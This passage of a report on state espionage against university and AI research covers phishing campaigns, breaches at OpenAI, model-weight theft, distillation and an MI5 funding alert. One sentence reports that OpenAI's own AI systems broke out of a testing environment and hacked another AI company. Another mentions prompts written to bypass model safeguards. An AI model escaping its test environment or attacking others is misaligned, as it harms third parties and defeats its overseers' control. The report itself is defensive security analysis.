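North Korea's Kimsuky group, active since about 2012, has used much the same trick for longer. American and South Korean agencies say it belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the intelligence agency that also runs Andariel. In June 2023 the agencies warned that Kimsuky was posing as journalists, academics and think-tank researchers to reach people who work on Korean affairs. Typically, the group first sent a harmless request for an interview or comments on a paper, then sent a malicious file or link after the target replied.

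The United States issued another warning in May 2024, explaining how Kimsuky made its emails look real. Organisations can publish a setting, called a DMARC policy, that instructs other mail servers to reject messages forged in their name. If the policy is missing or set to take no action, a forged message may arrive showing the organisation's genuine address. A professor's caution does not protect against this, because only the impersonated university can change its setting.

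The group does not always need malware. It has sometimes asked experts directly for their views on policy towards North Korea, and some have answered at length. This is not cyber espionage under the definition used earlier, because nobody enters a system without permission, but it still gives the regime the experts' views.

TA415, a group aligned with China, was interested in trade policy. In July and August 2025 it wrote to American government bodies, think tanks and academic organisations, posing as the chair of the US House committee on competition with China or as the US-China Business Council. Proofpoint believed the likely purpose was intelligence gathering (The Hacker News, 2025). *Chinese cyber group targets US policy bodies during trade talks* (Hipolito, 2025) reports that the two countries were in the middle of economic negotiations and that other companies call the group APT41.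 Proofpoint described American targets, and nobody has publicly confirmed a British victim or a theft of research.

The method matters more to an AI group than the subject. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* found that the emails led to an attempt to set up a remote tunnel through Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's popular code editor. Programmers use these tunnels to control one computer from another. An administrator might be surprised to see one on a trade economist's laptop, but AI researchers often work on remote machines, so one on their laptops would attract little attention.

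Researchers first found the 2026 campaign that used Antino among academics and policy specialists in Taiwan. Antino is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return to a machine unnoticed. Given that mix of victims, the attackers were more likely to be interested in politics than in laboratory results, though the choice of victims alone doesn't prove this.

### Physics and engineering departments in 2026

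One recent campaign comes closer to technical research, targeting the mail servers of physics and engineering departments at American and Canadian universities. Proofpoint has been tracking the hackers since May 2026. According to its *One Email Closer to the Edge*, they exploit publicly known flaws in Roundcube, a free webmail program, to steal passwords and install backdoors.

Proofpoint calls the group UNK_MassTraction and only suspects that it is aligned with China. The "UNK" label means that the company has not watched the activity for long enough to give it a permanent name. The choice of physics and engineering departments suggests that the group wanted technical research rather than foreign-policy information, although it could also use those mailboxes to find people to recruit or to attack someone else. British departments that run their own mail servers have the same weakness, and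 AI groups often sit in engineering faculties.

### What the hackers wanted

| Campaign | Apparent aim | Link to the UK | Loss of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mabna Institute, 2013–2017 | Journals and academic data from all fields | British universities among the victims | About 31.5 terabytes worldwide, according to US prosecutors |
| Later library phishing, 2018–2020 | University logins | British universities targeted in all three waves | No public figure |
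| APT29, 2020 | Vaccine research | British vaccine developers targeted | None confirmed, though the group had footholds in some organisations |
| TA453, 2021 | Views and contacts on the Middle East | SOAS scholars impersonated, British experts approached | None from SOAS, unclear for the targets |
| Kimsuky, since about 2012 | Views and contacts on Korea | No British institution named in the 2023 and 2024 warnings | Described in general terms, without a total |
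| TA415, 2025 | US trade policy towards China | No British victim named | None confirmed |
| UNK_MassTraction, 2026 | Unclear, possibly technical research | No British victim named | Password theft, with no confirmed theft of research |

APT29 is the only group in the table that a government has accused of seeking particular technical results from British researchers. The Mabna hackers also took scientific research, but they resold what they stole, which suggests that they wanted whatever they could get from university libraries. TA453, Kimsuky and TA415 were interested in people who know what a government might do next, so a professor's emails and contacts were probably more useful to them than anything in a laboratory.

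This difference affected how many people the hackers approached. Mabna could use almost any professor's password to get journal articles to sell, so it made sense to try more than 100,000 accounts. Hackers who want to know what a few experts think about nuclear talks can spend weeks on each of them. Because hundreds of staff get similar emails in a mass campaign, a university is much more likely to notice it than a patient correspondence with one member of staff.

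Mabna is the only campaign with a published estimate of how much academic data the hackers took. The NCSC has treated this large loss as fact, but it remains an allegation in the American courts. In the APT29 case, officials described successful break-ins but did not confirm that any vaccine data was taken. The SOAS case involved a confirmed break-in at the radio station's website and a confirmed attempt to steal passwords from others, with uncertain results. All three campaigns reached the UK, but no British research group has been publicly named as having lost a specific dataset or result to them.

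That is partly because a loss is harder to prove than an attempt. A phishing email stays in an inbox until someone deletes it, but investigators need detailed logs to tell which messages an intruder read. In 2021 the NCSC recommended a Microsoft log that records almost every email a user opens, but organisations got it by default only with certain licences. Without that log, a university might know that someone had entered a professor's mailbox but never find out which emails they read.

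The lack of British victims in the TA415 and UNK_MassTraction reports is also weak evidence that the UK was spared. Proofpoint gets most of its information from the email it handles for customers, so it can say little about universities that use other email security companies.

### How far this carries over to AI

The vaccine case is the closest precedent for the theft of AI research, because the hackers wanted results that would help their own country catch up or get ahead. It shows that an intelligence service can turn to a new scientific subject within months once its government needs it. The service may already have the credentials it needs. The 2020 advisory, as TechTarget quotes it, said that APT29 might "maintain a store of stolen credentials" for systems that became relevant later. A service could keep a password stolen from an obscure AI group today and use it once the group wins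 a defence contract, unless the university has changed it.

Vaccines were an unusual case because every government needed one at the same moment, only a few teams were close to having one, and a few months' delay meant more deaths. The NCSC called the vaccine campaign "time-bound". States' interest in AI has no such end date, which could make the threat last longer. But AI research is spread over thousands of groups that publish quickly, so there is less reason to steal from any particular one. The comparison works best for a group with something scarce, such as a model trained on data nobody else can collect, and poorly for one whose code is already online.

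The lack of confirmed theft in 2020 offers AI groups limited reassurance. The British vaccine teams had the attention of ministers and direct help from the NCSC, whose staff were working with Oxford and Imperial when the advisory came out, according to City A.M. A doctoral student training a model on hospital scans has no such help. If APT29 failed against the vaccine teams, that may have been because the defenders were expecting it.

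In the foreign-policy cases, TA453 and TA415 looked for experts who might know a government's plans. In AI, that is a small group, made up of academics who advise on export controls or regulation and staff at the AI Security Institute. Most researchers who improve image classifiers don't have this knowledge, but attackers could still use their accounts to reach people who do, because a message from a colleague's real account is more convincing than one from a stranger.

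The same method could be used against almost any AI researcher, because AI researchers are as used to messages from strangers as other academics are. An attacker would only have to change the pretext from the conference on Middle Eastern security to a workshop on model evaluation.

Mabna's motive is probably the least relevant to AI research, since so many AI papers are free to read that few people would need a stolen library login to get them. Its results are still a useful guide to what mass phishing can do. The hackers got into about 8,000 of the more than 100,000 accounts they targeted, or at most about 8%. At that rate, hackers targeting a research group of twelve people would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one password (1 − 0.92^12), assuming each person's chance of being caught was independent. Multi-factor authentication should make the figure lower today, though it does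 not stop every fake login page. If a university uses one password for its library, email and research storage, hackers who stole it to read journals could also get into the email and research files.

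## What campaigns against AI specialists and laboratories show

States have run campaigns against vaccine teams and Middle East scholars. A smaller set of cases directly involves AI specialists and companies, and nearly all the known targets in those cases are American.

### The invented AI policy committee

In July 2026, hackers emailed American AI policy experts while impersonating people those experts would be glad to hear from. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), released on 1 October, attributes the emails to a China-aligned group that the company calls TA419.

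From 8 July the hackers posed first as Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House science and technology office, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker, according to Markovic (2026), in *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*. They invited some people to join a non-existent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" and asked others to contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls and supply chains. In February the same group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The subject was very controversial at the time, so the analyst probably had opinions about it and a reason to reply.

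The first email contained no malicious link and did not ask for a password, so mail filters had little to detect. If the target replied, the hackers sent a shortened link that supposedly led to more information. It opened a fake version of OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service, where the target had to log in to read the documents. Otto (2026) explains in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* that part of the login ran through Microsoft's real systems, so the hackers could capture the session even if the target used multi-factor authentication.

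One target noticed the impersonation before any harm was done. KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, a Reuters story, identifies him as Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy. Engler thought the invitation from "Parker" felt "slightly, nebulously off". He asked other people in the field about it and realised he was dealing with an impostor. The real Parker knew of two people who had received such messages in early July.

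A university can't rely on its staff having Engler's instincts, but anyone can copy his second step, which was probably the best check available. An expert who doubted the SOAS invitations could have contacted the scholar through the university's staff directory, but a former official has no government address to look up. AI policy is a small field, so someone in it usually knows how to reach the supposed sender.

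Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets, which match the priorities of Chinese intelligence. Otto points out that the company did not directly tie the activity to the Chinese government, name any victims or say whether the hackers got into any accounts. Headlines about "Chinese spies" therefore go further than the published evidence.

The hackers approached fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations. The targets worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy, and Proofpoint thought this suggested "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone". Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, paraphrases this as an interest in policy rather than a desire to steal technology, but Proofpoint's wording, with "alone", allows for both. The choice of targets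 favours the policy explanation, because people who write about export controls rarely have access to model weights but may well know what the next controls will cover.

TA419's known targets since April 2025 have connections to American and Japanese organisations, but its method would need little adaptation for Britain. Parliamentary committees regularly ask academics for evidence on AI. Staff at the AI Security Institute deal with employees of Anthropic and other developers as part of their job, so an email from a supposed Anthropic researcher would seem less odd there than almost anywhere else. Proofpoint expects the group to keep impersonating real experts, according to Stan.

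### SugarGh0st and the attempt on OpenAI's staff

Two years earlier, in May 2024, a different group targeted people closer to the technology. The hackers, whom Proofpoint calls UNK_SweetSpecter, emailed fewer than ten people, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation. The emails concerned an AI tool, and the sender asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel". Anyone who opened the shortcut in the attached zip file would have seen a harmless document while a program called SugarGh0st started in the background. SugarGh0st gives an intruder remote control of a computer and can record what its owner types.

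Proofpoint did not name the organisation. That October, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) disclosed that the group had targeted the company's staff in May by posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. The month, the malware and the pretext all match, so the organisation was very probably OpenAI.

OpenAI said the attempts failed and that its security systems had kept the emails out of employees' work mailboxes. But the hackers had also written to personal accounts, which company mail filters do not cover. OpenAI learned of the campaign from another organisation's security team. If a company with its own threat investigators needed outside help to spot a handful of emails, a university department is likely to need it too.

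Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, which produces text and images. The best evidence is whom they chose and how few people they wrote to. Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May about American plans to limit China's access to such technology. The timing is weaker evidence, because Proofpoint first saw the malicious files on the same day, so the hackers had presumably picked their targets before the story appeared. Earlier American restrictions could still have given them the same motive.

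The evidence for who was responsible was weaker still. Researchers at Cisco had found signs that SugarGh0st's operators used Chinese, and Proofpoint found the same signs in the group's earlier campaigns but added no further evidence. Language can suggest where hackers come from but not who employs them, and OpenAI described SweetSpecter only as a "suspected China-based adversary". SweetSpecter's earlier targets included a South Asian government body, which fits an intelligence service better than a business rival.

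The 2024 campaign is a more relevant warning for most AI research groups than TA419's, because the hackers wanted people who understood the technology. The targets may not all have been OpenAI employees, since Proofpoint described a campaign that reached academia and government service as well as private industry. A British lecturer who works one day a week at a company laboratory could attract the same interest while using a university laptop that the company's security team doesn't monitor.

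### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI

Nobody has shown that either phishing campaign succeeded, but a hacker did get into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story, relies on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident. They said the hacker copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

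OpenAI's executives told employees about the break-in at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not consider it a threat to national security because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They did not tell the FBI. The public learned of the break-in more than a year later.

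The case has not been linked to a state, largely because OpenAI did not think there was a link. The company may have had good reasons, but it has not published them. An intelligence agency could have compared the traces with secret material that OpenAI did not have. Nothing published points towards China or any other government, so the incident doesn't belong on a list of state attacks. Some employees worried that China could later steal the company's technology in the same way, but their fears are not evidence of who carried out this intrusion. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to prevent such theft.

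A more recent incident gives another reason not to assume that a government is responsible. In July 2026, O'Brien reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that OpenAI's own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company.

The 2023 intrusion also shows how valuable a group's internal chat is to an intruder. Researchers use it to complain about failed training runs, paste code and argue about what to try next. Someone who reads a year of these messages could learn most of what a formal log of failed experiments contains, without access to the supercomputer. Many groups keep every message and forget to remove people from the chat after they leave.

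### The record on stolen weights

Discussions about a model's design are worth less to a thief than the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it mentioned other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. The trade-secrets case against a former Google engineer involved an insider rather than a break-in.

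The finding covers only confirmed and publicly documented thefts, and it does not extend to 2026. A company might suspect a theft but lack the logs to prove it, or it might have proof and keep quiet, as OpenAI did about a smaller loss.

The latest evidence concerns how easily a theft could happen. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 Financial Times report on security reviews of the two companies. Two people familiar with the matter said both were at or just below level 3 of 5 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. The reviews warned of what such hackers could do but did not report that they had done it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes protecting model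 weights from the most capable attackers as among the hardest problems in AI security.

No theft has come to light, even though states have such an opportunity. A state may have succeeded without anyone noticing, the operation may be harder than the ratings suggest, or China's intelligence services may see little need for it while Chinese companies build strong models of their own. The public evidence is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

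A model's size may be part of the difficulty. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending it over the one-gigabit-per-second connection in the earlier example would take almost four and a half hours, compared with about two minutes for a 14-gigabyte model. A company can also limit how much data may leave the machines that hold its weights. A university would find this harder because of its heavy research traffic.

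The lack of a confirmed theft from the big companies should therefore not much reassure a British university group, whose files are smaller and whose defences are probably weaker. Its better protection is that most of its models are worth less and it often gives them away.

### Distillation

Someone who can't steal a model's weights may still be able to copy much of what the model does through distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until it answers similarly.

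Suppose the dementia group puts its model on a website where doctors can upload a scan and get the probability of dementia. A copier uploads 20,000 scans, records the results and uses them to train its own model, the student, to imitate the group's model, the teacher. For one scan, the teacher gives an 80% chance of dementia and the student gives 60%. Cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch, is then −(0.8 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4), or about 0.59. It would fall to its minimum, about 0.50, if the student also gave 80%. Training repeatedly adjusts the student's weights to reduce this number across all the scans. The student gains much of the teacher's diagnostic skill without the copier needing any of the diagnoses that the hospital spent years collecting. A chatbot returns text instead of a probability, so a copier trains the student to produce similar text.

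| | Stealing the weights | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the copier gets | The model itself | A different model that is good at whatever the copier asked about |
| What the copier needs | A way into the storage system | Access to the model's answers, plus chips and a model to train |
| What the owner might notice | Unusual logins or a large transfer | Very many questions, or suspiciously systematic ones |
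| State cyber espionage? | Yes, if the intruder works for a state | Usually not, because the owner granted the access |

Developers also distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission.

American accusations grew more specific during 2026. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his claim that they used proxy accounts to hide and wrote prompts that bypassed the models' safeguards to expose proprietary information. In September three US security agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's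 *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Anthropic put the number of laboratories at seven. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that they used proxy networks, fake accounts and exchanges harvested from users. Anthropic's total doesn't necessarily conflict with the agencies' total, because the agencies considered four companies' models and Anthropic considered only its own. Neither total measures how much the attacks improved the accused companies' models.

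The developers' own records are probably the best evidence, but outsiders cannot inspect them, and the developers compete with the companies they accuse. Records can show that thousands of accounts behaved as if one person controlled them, but they are weaker evidence of what the account holders did with the answers, since a customer may also send many questions to test a model or build a product on it.

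It is also unclear how far the Chinese state is involved. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026) reports that the agencies alleged "potential government knowledge". A government may know what its companies are doing without having ordered it. China's repeated denials of cyber espionage don't settle this either, because a company could use fake accounts to distil a model without breaking into anything.

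#### Whether it is theft

American officials and analysts tend to describe distillation as theft. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a congressional committee more broadly of China's "illicit campaign" to acquire American AI capabilities. The argument for calling distillation theft is that the copier deceives the developer about who is using its model and why, then gets cheaply what the developer spent heavily to create. The copier can also leave out the developer's safeguards.

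Those who defend the copying can point out that the developer still has its model and sends answers to anyone who opens an account. AI companies are also poorly placed to complain, since they trained their own models on other people's writing. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. This is embarrassing for the developers, but even if it was wrong to take the newspaper's articles without permission, that hardly excuses lying on an account application to copy a model.

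Most of what the Americans describe seems closer to deception and breach of contract than to theft, and the difference affects what a security team looks for. If model weights are stolen, the team can look for an intruder on the network. Distillation may involve no intruder, so the team would have to look for patterns in the questions put to the model. But if someone distilling a model logs in with a real customer's stolen password, that is unauthorised access, and it is cyber espionage if they do it for a state.

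The distillation accusations already involve a laboratory with its headquarters in London, because Gemini, one of the models on the agencies' list, comes from Google DeepMind. A university group that offers a specialised model through a public website could also lose much of the model's value to distillation, even if it keeps the weights secure. Anthropic's mention of harvested exchanges should worry researchers who use commercial models through unofficial resellers, because a reseller that passes questions along may be able to keep a copy, including any unpublished code pasted into them.

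### The public record on UK AI groups

The evidence here contains no publicly confirmed case of a state breaking into a UK AI research group. The published accounts of TA419, SugarGh0st and the 2023 OpenAI intrusion include no named British victim, and press coverage of the CETaS study includes no theft from a named UK group. The hackers behind the fake login pages of 2020 seem to have wanted library access, and nothing published links the UK Biobank listings to a government.

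The claim that foreign states are already stealing from such groups is an inference. It may be sound, given MI5's warning about China's interest in AI and the NCSC's judgement that theft from universities was almost certain. But vice-chancellors deciding how much to spend on security should know that it does not come from a documented British case.

The lack of a public case should lower the estimate of how much theft has happened, but only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has broken into at least one UK AI group, and an 80% chance that such an intrusion would have stayed out of the news. The lack of a public case should then reduce their first estimate to about 44% (0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5)). If they thought an intrusion had only a 20% chance of staying secret, the estimate would fall to about 17%.

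The cases in the United States suggest that the first assumption is closer to the truth. The public heard about TA419 because a security company was watching for it and decided to publish. It heard about the 2023 intrusion because two people told a newspaper, and the target was one of the most closely watched companies in the world. A lecturer's group in a British engineering department attracts no such attention. Even if the university found an intruder there, it might announce only a "cyber incident", and nobody outside would learn that the files concerned AI or that the evidence pointed to a state.

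The lack of public reports is also better evidence against some kinds of theft than others. If someone had offered a British group's stolen data for sale, a stranger might have noticed, as happened with UK Biobank. An intelligence service that wanted the files for its own use would have no reason to advertise them. UK law requires an organisation to report a breach of personal data to the data regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. That rule covers patients' scans but not code, failed experiments or, in most cases, model weights, so a university that lost only those would not have to tell the data regulator.

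## Checking the routes that need no hacking

A foreign state can get a research group's data, code or expertise without breaking into anything. It can pay for a joint project, recruit someone who already has access, or benefit when an employee copies files before leaving. An institution that looks only at hacking will underestimate how exposed it is. Chatham House's *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (2026) treats unauthorised transfer and misuse of UK research as dangers alongside theft.

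Funding deserves attention first, because MI5 has publicly accused Chinese intelligence of paying for AI research to which British academics contributed.

### The espionage alert of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 MI5 warned universities about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), also translated as the China Academy of General Technology. MI5 said the institute had "very strong ties" to China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), and that its "primary purpose" was to fund academic research that makes the MSS technically better at spying. *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that MI5 had identified more than 100 UK-linked academics who contributed to projects that the MSS funded through the institute. The topics included AI, cybersecurity, covert communications systems and steganography, which is hiding a message inside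 an ordinary file or object.

MI5 accepted that many academics and institutions had dealt with CGTRI in good faith, because its links to the MSS were obscure. Some may not have known that it was paying for the project. Times Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026) reported that all of the academics had contributed "unknowingly", but MI5 did not say that all of them had.

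MI5 advised universities to review any work with the institute immediately and to find out who ultimately pays for any collaboration with a Chinese institution. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to all vice-chancellors asking them to help staff "end all arrangements" with the institute, according to ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026).

China's embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and formally protested. AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the embassy also told British intelligence to stop undermining research cooperation between the two countries.

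This was the first time MI5 had independently published such an alert. In Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026), David Kernohan writes that officials had until then mostly spoken privately to university leaders and research managers. He infers that this probably had not worked well enough.

### What MI5 asserts and what outsiders can check

The passages of the alert that journalists quoted contain MI5's conclusions but not the intelligence behind them. Outsiders can check MI5's claim that the institute paid for research involving British academics, because academic papers normally name their funders. In *Sheffield professor collaborated on work funded by a front for Chinese intelligence*, published nine days after the alert, Simpson (2026) reported finding three papers that the institute had funded, with a Sheffield professor among the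 collaborators. This supports MI5's claim about funding, but it is not evidence that the institute works for Chinese intelligence. The headline takes that claim from MI5.

| Claim | Public evidence |
| --- | --- |
| CGTRI funds research involving UK academics | Three papers found by Simpson |
| CGTRI has very strong ties to the MSS | MI5's statement, which the Chinese embassy denies |
| More than 100 UK-linked academics contributed | MI5's count, with no public list of names |
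| The research makes the MSS better at spying | MI5's statement, which the topics make plausible |

China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026) summarises Guardian reporting that goes further than the quoted parts of the alert. According to that summary, MI5 believes it has clear evidence that sensitive information went back to Chinese intelligence. The Guardian also understood that some academics had received honours as well as research money. Both points may be true, but outsiders can't assess evidence that MI5 hasn't made public.

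There is still good reason to take the accusation seriously. The British government was seeking better relations with Beijing at the time and had approved plans for a very large new Chinese embassy in London, so it had a diplomatic motive to keep quiet. MI5 would also look foolish if an institute it had named turned out to be harmless. These reasons make a careless accusation less likely, but they don't show whether all of the hundred or so academics gave the MSS something useful.

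The figure of 100 covers all the topics, and MI5 has not said how many of the academics worked on AI. "UK-linked" may also be looser than "UK-based", the phrase Reuters used. The academics contributed to projects that the institute funded, but they may not all have received money from it.

The same summary of the Guardian's story describes the research as stolen, which is probably the wrong word for most of it, because the academics took part willingly and some of the results appeared in journals that anyone can read. An intelligence service that funds research still gets more than the published paper. It can choose the question, see results months early and ask for the code, and it gets to know the best researchers in the field.

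The alert is the most direct official evidence so far that Chinese intelligence wants UK AI research. It adds nothing to the public record on hacking, because MI5 described funding rather than a break-in.

### Two offences under the National Security Act

MI5 reminded academics of two offences in the National Security Act 2023. Section 3 makes it a crime to do something that a person knows, or ought reasonably to know, is likely to materially assist a foreign intelligence service (Stan, 2026, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*). The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison (Jones, 2026, *MI5 tells universities to review ties to China-linked research funder*).

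The offence covers only help with activities that take place in the UK, or that take place abroad and harm the UK's safety or interests. This may be why MI5 added in the alert that MSS espionage "poses a threat to UK national security". Without that link, a researcher could argue that helping the MSS with purely domestic Chinese matters was not an offence under section 3.

Section 17 makes it an offence for a person to obtain, accept or keep a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service if they know, or ought reasonably to know, where it comes from. A benefit can be money, something that might lead to money, or information. Reasonable payment for goods or services is exempt only if supplying them is not itself an offence, so a consultancy fee for work that breaks section 3 would not be exempt.

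The phrase "ought reasonably to know" means that prosecutors don't have to prove what a researcher actually knew. Before the alert, someone who looked up CGTRI might have found nothing worrying, but the same search should now bring up a warning from MI5. Wonkhe concludes that anyone doing research with the institute's support ought to know about its links to the MSS.

That is convincing for a researcher who knows that CGTRI is the funder, but less so for one who doesn't. Under the Act, what people ought to know is judged "having regard to other matters known to them". A lecturer who doesn't know that the institute is involved does not become guilty just because MI5 has published a warning on its website. The lecturer would find it harder to plead ignorance if the vice-chancellor had forwarded the warning and the lecturer had then avoided asking who was paying.

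MI5 told anyone who continues with research ultimately funded by CGTRI to take independent legal advice. The alert therefore both warns the innocent and makes it easier to prosecute those who carry on.

### A co-author whose partner has a hidden funder

Suppose a British lecturer has built a model that detects messages hidden in photographs. A professor at a Chinese university proposes a joint paper on making it more accurate. The lecturer sends the code and a list of the images the model gets wrong. The professor's group runs the experiments with a grant from CGTRI that comes through a provincial laboratory. The lecturer gets no money and has never heard of the institute.

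The MSS could use this work even if it never sees the lecturer's other research. The list of errors shows which ways of hiding a message the model misses, so a spy could choose one of those. The paper might report only an overall error rate, which would be much less useful to a spy.

Before 30 September 2026, the lecturer would have had little reason to suspect anything. After the alert, the legal position depends on what the lecturer learns. If the draft paper's acknowledgements name the China Academy of General Technology, the lecturer can connect the name to MI5's warning and takes a serious risk under section 3 by continuing. If they name only the provincial laboratory, the case is much less clear. The topic is on MI5's list and the partner is Chinese, but the same is true of many projects that have nothing to do with the MSS.

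The obvious next step is for the lecturer to ask the professor where the laboratory's funding comes from. A clear answer with a grant document may settle the matter. If the professor refuses to answer, the lecturer knows that something is being withheld, and a court could take that into account. The refusal doesn't prove that the MSS is involved, since the professor may not know or may be bound by a confidentiality clause.

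Section 17 matters less here because the lecturer has received nothing. It would matter more if the institute had paid for a conference trip or given the lecturer a prize. The section can also apply to benefits accepted innocently in the past, because the offence includes keeping them. A researcher who still has equipment or unspent grant money from CGTRI should get legal advice about that too.

Ending the project on 1 October would remove most of the legal risk from then on, but would not bring the code back. The lecturer's university should also check whether the professor's group still has accounts on its systems.

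### Why the ultimate funder is hard to trace

The lecturer's university would probably have checked the Chinese university before it approved the project. It might also have checked the provincial laboratory if somebody had mentioned it. To find CGTRI, it would have had to look at payments between two organisations in China.

The UK has no national database of international research collaborations, and Wonkhe points out that even with one, it would be very hard to trace where an overseas partner's money originally came from. A 2023 law on free speech in universities would let England's higher education regulator monitor overseas funding, but that power is not in force. It is also meant to protect academic freedom, and a register of money received by English universities would not include a grant that stays in China.

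A search by name can also miss papers, because the institute has at least two English names and a paper may use either of them, an abbreviation or a slightly different translation. It is safer to search for the Chinese name, 中国通用技术研究院, as well. Times Higher Education describes the institute as part of a state-owned conglomerate. If that is right, investigators could search for the conglomerate's name too. An intelligence service can also replace an exposed front with a new one, which a search for the old name would miss.

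Funding acknowledgements usually appear at the end of a paper, and researchers often write them last, when the British side may already have shared its data and code. Some funders may not appear at all, because a Chinese university can pool money from several sources and credit only its own programme. The British lecturer's Chinese partner may not know who these funders are either.

Checking the funding also takes a lot of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university has 400 projects with Chinese partners and needs two working days to trace the money behind each one. That comes to 800 days, or more than three and a half years for one person who works 220 days a year. The university could start with the topics on MI5's list, but AI now appears in so many projects that this may not shorten the job much.

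The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), a visa check, requires certain international students and researchers to get clearance before they study or research sensitive subjects. MI5 said in 2022 that more than 50 students linked to China's armed forces had left after the government tightened the scheme. But ATAS doesn't cover co-authors who stay in China and work by email, because they don't need a British visa.

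On 26 October a Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, told Parliament that the government had no current plans to reform ATAS in response to the alert. He said universities remain responsible for checking their own international collaborations, with advice from the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team, according to UK Parliament's *China General Technology Research Institute* (2026). That makes universities responsible for finding a hidden funder, though MI5 has far better means of doing so. A week after Elmore's statement, MPs complained that the research security system "lacks agility and speed", as Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026) reported.

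### Recruitment through job platforms

A state can also approach a researcher directly. In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that Chinese spies were aggressively using online job platforms to recruit people with access to sensitive information. China's embassy in London called the warning "malicious slander", according to AsiaOne.

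MI5 had already warned MPs, peers and parliamentary staff about the method in November 2025. According to the UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*, MI5 named two online profiles of headhunters who it believed were working for Chinese intelligence officers to build relationships on sites such as LinkedIn. That alert was about politics, and the June warning covered anyone with sensitive access. Neither shows how many AI researchers have received such offers.

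A recruiter using this method might offer a postdoctoral researcher £500 for a short report on British AI policy, based entirely on public sources. The second report pays £1,000, and the client would like "some insight from inside the field". For the third, the client asks what a government committee is likely to recommend, or how an unreleased model performed in tests. Each request is only slightly worse than the one before, so the researcher never makes a decision to become a spy. By the third report, the earlier payments make it embarrassing to tell the university.

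Older cases followed a similar course without a job website. MI5 described a maritime scientist in Estonia who passed information to Chinese handlers claiming to work for a think tank. In Germany, a retired political scientist and his wife, who ran a foreign policy think tank, passed information to Chinese intelligence for almost ten years. None of these people worked on AI, but the cases show that the method can work on academics and go on for a long time.

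A researcher's online profile helps the recruiter choose whom to approach, and may show that a contract is about to end. Someone on a short contract at the Alan Turing Institute or the AI Security Institute could be very glad of well-paid consultancy work. Honest recruiters look for the same people, so the offer alone is a poor sign of espionage, and a request for unpublished material or for secrecy is a much better one.

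### The Google engineer

The clearest proven theft of AI secrets by an insider was in the United States. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had uploaded confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account over about a year from May 2022. The files described the company's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer.

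Prosecutors said Ding copied text from the files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. His job gave him access to the files, so he did not need to steal a password or exploit a software flaw. While employed by Google, he was also involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded.

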